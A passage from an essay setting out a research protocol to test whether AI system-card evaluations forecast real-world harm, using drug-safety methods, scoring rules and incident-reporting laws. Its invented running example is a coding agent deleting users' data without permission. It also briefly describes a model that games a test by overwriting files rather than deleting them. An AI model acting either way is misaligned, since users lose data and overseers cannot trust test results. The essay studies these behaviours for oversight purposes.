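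*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of medicines for rare diseases, comes closer to checking a forecast. Of the 31 medicines that had a serious safety event after approval, 23 already had a boxed warning, which the FDA then strengthened, and eight got a new one. The FDA had therefore already flagged most of the medicines that had serious events, although it may have watched those more closely.

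A comparison for AI would need to use the test results themselves. The protocol below uses the same example at every step, a coding agent that deletes a user's data without permission. This harm can happen without anyone misusing the agent, and the loss is fairly easy to recognise. The numbers are invented.

### Step 1: choose the pairs and extract the claims

The unit of study is one version of a model paired with one category of harm. For example, Model A and data deletion are one pair, and Model A and harassment are another. The version matters because one name can cover several releases that behave differently, as GPT-4o did.

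The team should list every pair before it looks for incidents, including those for models with no known problems. Otherwise the sample will consist mostly of well-known failures.

For each pair, the team needs a claim from the system card that could have proved wrong. "Model B respects users' files" is too vague. Suppose the card also reports that B deleted files without permission in 0.2% of test tasks, compared with 0.4% for A. The team can turn that into a forecast with a simple rule:

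forecast for B = A's real rate × (B's test rate ÷ A's test rate)

If A caused 8 serious deletions per million sessions in real use, the forecast for B is 4 per million. This forecast assumes that real behaviour improves in proportion to test results. That is doubtful, since OpenAI's tests of replies to users in distress overstated the improvement in two of three categories. But the team has to choose a forecasting rule before it sees the outcomes, because afterwards it could find one that made almost any test look predictive.

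Two people who don't know the outcomes should extract the claims separately, recording the numbers, the test conditions and what the developer concluded. The team should report how often the two agreed. Hiding the outcome is hard for famous cases, but the team can remove names and dates from the cards and hire people from outside the field to do the extraction.

If a card contains no claim about a category, the coders should record that and keep the pair. Otherwise a study of sycophancy would omit the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.

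### Step 2: define the harm, then look for it

The team also fixes its definitions of harm in advance. For deleted data, three levels might be enough:

| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| Minor | The user restores the data within an hour |
| Serious | The user loses at least a day's work or can never recover the data |
| Critical | The loss interrupts an essential service or leads to an injury |

The main outcome is the number of serious and critical deletions. Minor ones are still misbehaviour by the model, and the team can count them separately.

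Drug research shows how much the definition matters. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69%. That is more than double Downing's 32%, but Mooghali and colleagues also counted new entries in the "warnings and precautions" part of the label. With only the three kinds of event that Downing used, the figure would be at most 12 of 52, or 23%.

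The choice of records also affects which problems a team finds. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* identified 53 new medicines that had prompted a safety communication or withdrawal in at least one of four countries. France's regulator had issued a communication for 50 of them and Spain's for only 21, so a team relying on Spanish records would have missed 32 of the 53.

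Two sources together cover more cases than one, and they make it possible to estimate how many both missed. Suppose reviewers find 12 serious deletions in the developer's logs and users report 10, with 8 on both lists, for a total of 14 separate cases. The reviewers found 8 of the 10 that users reported, or 80%. If they found 80% of all cases, the true total is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15, so both sources missed about one. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if the deletions that users report are also the easiest to find in the logs, which seems likely.

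The team should search equally hard for harm from every model. Mooghali and colleagues found safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, but for only 24 of the other 39. Closer study probably uncovered more problems, although the FDA may also have asked for those analyses for drugs whose safety it already doubted.

### Step 3: measure use and fix the follow-up period

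The denominator should include only sessions in which the harm could have happened. For Model B, those are the sessions in which it had permission to change files. Adding millions of ordinary chats would make the model look safer without providing any more evidence about its safety.

The team also records the date of every change to the model, its standing instructions and its safeguards. Suppose the plan is to follow B for 90 days, but on day 60 the developer makes B ask for confirmation before deleting anything. The forecast was for B without that step, so the main comparison ends on day 60, after 3 million eligible sessions. If a burst of deletions prompted the change, stopping there will overstate the usual rate, so the team should also report the last 30 days.

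Every model needs the same follow-up period, set in advance and long enough for the harm to appear. In Downing's study, half of the medicines that had a safety event had their first one more than 4.2 years after approval, and three quarters had it more than 2.5 years after. A study that stopped at two years would have missed most of these first events. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* left out medicines approved after 2012 because too little time had passed for their postapproval trials to finish.

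Ninety days is probably long enough to detect deleted files, which people tend to notice quickly, but much too short to detect emotional dependence or a weapons project that takes years.

### Step 4: compare the tests with simple forecasts

A test that forecasts well is still useless if everyone could have made the same forecast without it. The obvious baseline is to assume that the new model will behave like the last one. For Model B, that baseline gives 24 serious deletions in 3 million sessions (8 per million), while the forecast from the system card is 12. This baseline can be hard to improve on, as OpenAI found with its preregistered forecasts for GPT-5.4.

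Another baseline is the predictions of people who haven't seen the test results. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan suggests a control group that knows only basic facts about a model, such as its size and how much computing went into training it. If this group predicts B's deletions as accurately as people who have read the system card, the tests added little to the prediction.

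### Step 5: score the forecasts

The scoring rule should reward forecasters for saying what they believe, but some natural rules don't. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that Model B will cause a critical deletion, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the deletion happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest forecast of 30% has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A forecast of 0% has an average penalty of 0.30, so the forecaster does better by claiming there is no risk.

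Squaring the distance, which gives the Brier score, removes this incentive. A forecast of 30% then has the lowest average penalty of any forecast, at 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a forecast of 0% and 0.25 for 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule **proper** if forecasters get the best average score by reporting their true belief.

For counts, the team can use another proper rule, the logarithmic score:

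score = −ln(probability that the forecast gave to what happened)

Lower is better. If deletions happen independently and the forecast number is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k deletions as e^(−λ)λᵏ ÷ k!. The team estimated 15 serious deletions for Model B.

| | Expected deletions | Chance of exactly 15 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the system card | 12 | 7.2% | 2.63 |
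| Same rate as Model A | 24 | 1.5% | 4.23 |

The result was about five times as likely under the system card's forecast as under the baseline's, so the test did better for this pair. But deletions may not be independent. If one faulty update wipes a hundred users' files, the team should count it as one event or use a distribution that allows for clusters.

The team also checks calibration, because a score shows which forecast did better but not what was wrong with the other. A forecast of 12 deletions implies about an 80% chance of a count from 8 to 16. Across many pairs, about 80% of the outcomes should fall inside their forecast's 80% range. If only half do, the forecasts are too confident. The team can also add up the expected and actual deletions for all the models to see whether the forecasts were too low or too high overall.

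Chan considers having regulators penalise underestimates of danger more heavily, but points out that this would encourage developers to overestimate. A regulator could avoid this by keeping a proper scoring rule for the forecasts and being cautious in its decisions, for example by requiring safeguards whenever a forecast reaches half the level it considers dangerous. But a proper scoring rule only rewards honesty in people who care about their score. A developer might accept a bad score if a high forecast would stop it from launching a product.

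### How many models the study needs

A study of one pair can't show whether a test works in general. To see whether models with worse scores do more harm, the team needs enough models to tell a real correlation from chance. The usual approximation for the number is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ artanh(r))² + 3

Here r is the true correlation. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. If r is 0.5, artanh(r) is 0.549 and n, the number of models needed, is about 29. If r is 0.3, n is about 85.

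The 29 models have to be independent, and independent models are scarce. Counting several harm categories for each release doesn't fully make up for having fewer releases, because a release that does badly in one category often does badly in others. For example, 5 categories from each of 8 releases give 40 pairs. If results from the same release have a correlation of 0.5, the correction used earlier for prompts that share a template reduces these to 40 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13 independent pairs, and the study's power falls to roughly 40%. Even the 8 releases may not be independent, since a developer often builds one model from the last.

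The team should also calculate the correlation within each category, because mixing categories can inflate it, as in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT.

Pairs with little use add almost no evidence. With only 300,000 sessions, for example, the two forecasts for Model B would have been 1.2 and 2.4 deletions, and a count of one or two would do little to show which forecast was better.

### Four designs

The protocol so far is for a cohort study, which follows a group of releases from the day each came out. Researchers can use three other designs to answer questions they can't answer with a cohort study, or to answer the same questions with less work.

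| Design | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort of releases | Whether models with worse test results had higher rates of harm | Whether safeguards hid dangers that the tests had predicted |
| Case-control study | Whether tests flagged the models that later caused rare harms | How likely a flagged model is to cause harm |
| Retesting old models | Whether the original test missed an ability the model already had | Whether anyone used the ability to do harm |
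| Registered forecasts | Whether the developer could predict the outcome in advance | Why the forecast was right or wrong |

A case-control study starts with the incidents. Suppose investigators find 20 model versions that caused a critical deletion (the cases) and choose 60 that didn't, with similar release dates and amounts of use (the controls). Pre-release tests had flagged 12 of the 20 cases and 15 of the 60 controls. The odds of a flag are 12 to 8 among the cases and 15 to 45 among the controls, so the odds ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.33, or 4.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 13.

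This design suits rare harms, because the team doesn't have to wait for them to happen in a random sample. But it can't give the probability that a flagged model will cause harm, because the team chooses how many controls to include. The cases also come from incident reports, which are biased towards famous models. If those models are also tested more, the cases will have more flags for that reason alone.

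Retesting helps explain a failed forecast. If Model B deletes far more files after release than expected, researchers can retest the original version with the software that customers used. If it also deletes more files in the new test, the original test probably missed something. If it doesn't, users may have been giving the model different work than the tasks in the test.

A retrospective comparison requires access to the old model, and companies retire old models. Abraham and Bucknall note in *Silent Updates* (2026) that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. They also found that six of nine developers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, mostly in clauses about competing products. Researchers with enough computing power can avoid both problems by using open-weight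 models.

Registering forecasts in advance is the best protection against hindsight bias. Before releasing Model C, a developer would give an outside body its expected rate of serious deletions, the definitions, the follow-up period and a list of the safeguards. The developer should forecast the rate both with and without any extra safeguards. But each release adds only one result per category, and the team has to wait for it.

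A sensible order would be to run a small cohort study first, mostly to find out which data are missing, and then register forecasts for the next releases. Case-control studies would cover harms too rare for either method.

### Predicting one test from another

Two proposals don't need data on harm because they check whether results on one set of tests predict results on another. Chan proposes testing how well developers can forecast their models' results. A developer first runs an initial set of tests on its model. A regulator then describes a second set, which the developer can't run, and the developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task. If only half of these yes-or-no predictions are right, the developer probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations.

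The regulator could respond by asking for more tests or closer monitoring, or by blocking the release. Chan is unsure this is worth the trouble. A developer could run the extra tests without predicting anything, and perhaps nobody can predict such results well, which would make comparing developers pointless.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking AI agents by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between an agent's rank on one set of tasks and its rank on another. It describes a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The table compares the public rankings with those from a hidden test.

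| Track | Teams compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20 | 0.69 |
| Execution | 13 | −0.13 |

The planning rankings were fairly similar on the public and hidden tests, but scores were an average of 11.3 points lower on the hidden test, so the public test predicted agents' rankings better than their scores. For execution, the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. That is too wide to show that the public ranking had no predictive value, but it does rule out a correlation of 0.85, which Patel and colleagues treat as the mark of good transfer.

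They suggest three checks of increasing difficulty. The first uses new tasks of the same kind, the second uses different equipment (ranking agents on chillers, then testing them on pumps), and the third rewords the requests or adds irrelevant details. In one of the studies they draw on, an agent's success rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were worded as a machine operator might word them.

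Their proposed ranking formula starts with an agent's average score, then subtracts penalties for an unstable rank and for uneven results across tasks:

PV = α × average score − β × instability of rank − γ × spread of scores

The weights α, β and γ haven't been chosen yet, and the formula hasn't been tested. Its name is also a little confusing, because the formula measures how consistent an agent is. A correlation describes how well a test ranks many agents, so a single agent can't have one.

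Both proposals are more useful for finding bad tests than for confirming good ones. A developer that can't predict the results of a second set of deletion tests probably can't predict deletions in real use either, but predicting those results correctly doesn't show that it can predict real use. Patel and colleagues make a similar point about their easiest check, and acknowledge having no data that links their rankings to results in actual workplaces.

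### Treating a test as a surrogate endpoint

Drug regulators have a stricter standard for when one measurement can stand in for another. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* divides surrogate endpoints into those that are candidates, those that are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and those that are validated. Blood pressure is validated because many trials of different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes.

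Correlation alone isn't enough to validate a surrogate. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) gives the example of heart attack survivors. Those with more than ten premature heartbeats an hour are much more likely to die suddenly, so researchers tried three drugs to prevent these deaths. The drugs greatly reduced the premature heartbeats but markedly increased deaths.

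Improving a model's test score may not reduce harm, even if the score correlates with harm across models. Suppose models that delete fewer files in tests also delete fewer in real use. A developer then trains a model to avoid the delete command, and its score improves. If the model starts overwriting files instead, users lose just as much data.

A team needs evidence both that models with better scores do less harm and that harm falls when a developer changes a model to improve its score. To test the second, it can compare versions of a model from before and after a targeted fix, as OpenAI did for its models' replies to users in distress.

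*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a paper on prostate cancer, describes the thresholds used by a German institute that assesses medical evidence. The institute considers a surrogate highly reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at or above 0.85, invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70, and uncertain otherwise.

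This standard is hard to meet for AI. With 29 independent models, a team would need to observe a correlation of about 0.93 to call a test highly reliable. If it observed 0.5, the confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.73, and the test would remain in the uncertain group. The team could conclude that the test has some value, but not that it could replace data on harm.

Drug regulation itself often falls short of this ideal. The FDA says it approved 45% of new drugs between 2010 and 2012 based on a surrogate endpoint. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints* (Jordan, 2024) reports that researchers checked 37 surrogates on the agency's list for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, they found no published meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of several trials) of the surrogate's link to any clinical outcome.

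### Where the comparison with drugs fails

AI developers keep changing their models and safeguards after release, whereas a drug's ingredients normally stay the same after approval. Developers also replace models within months, often before a slow harm could appear. Researchers who waited four years for the first safety event would usually be studying a model that nobody uses any more.

Drug trials measure the health of people taking the drug, while most AI tests involve no users, so the gap between test and outcome is wider for AI. Attackers also constantly look for ways to make models more dangerous and share what they find, which patients rarely do with their medicine.

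AI researchers can retest an old model if someone has kept it. This gives them a large advantage over medical researchers, who can't return patients to the state they were in before a trial.

### Who holds the data

Most of the protocol's data exist, but outsiders can get only a small part of them.

| What the team needs | Who has it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Developers and government institutes | Summary scores in system cards |
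| Sessions for each version | Developers and cloud companies | Occasional totals for a whole product |
| Changes to safeguards and instructions | Developers | Some release notes |
| Records of deletions | Developers and the users affected | A few selected cases |
| Losses | Users, employers, insurers and courts | News articles, lawsuits and incident databases |

Even checking whether a system card describes the model people use is hard. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic names a fixed version that it tested and that customers can request, and some of its results come from other versions. No company gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the one in the published tests.

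A company can also change a model without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The version is harder to identify in a chatbot than in a programming interface, since none of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot disclosed exactly which version it was running.

Abraham and Bucknall's standard is strict because outsiders would have to confirm that the model's weights, instructions and classifiers all match. A team that trusts a developer's own records could still do the comparison. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. A low score reflects only what a company discloses, so it isn't evidence that the company swapped models dishonestly. The problem looks fixable, because Replicate, a company that hosts models, gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents, which lets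 researchers check later that they are using exactly the same version.

### What the law requires developers to report

The incident-reporting laws in the EU, California and New York differ in what they cover and how quickly developers must report it.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay |
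| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including catastrophic harm and loss of control of a model that causes injury or death | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |

The EU's duty applies only to models the Act classes as posing a systemic risk. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Model B's 15 serious deletions would fall far below that. Under the EU Act, one of them might count as serious harm to property if the loss were large enough.

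The reports will therefore be most useful for case-control studies of the worst events, provided the authorities let researchers see them. California will produce an annual summary, but it will anonymise and combine the details, so researchers couldn't match an incident to a system card. The incident reports also don't have to include the number of sessions, which researchers would need to calculate an incident rate.

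SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, which gives a team a dated claim to compare with later harm. For ordinary harms like deleted files, the team would still need the developer's cooperation. A developer that didn't want to share its logs could let an outside auditor count the sessions and serious deletions for each version, and publish only those totals and the dates.
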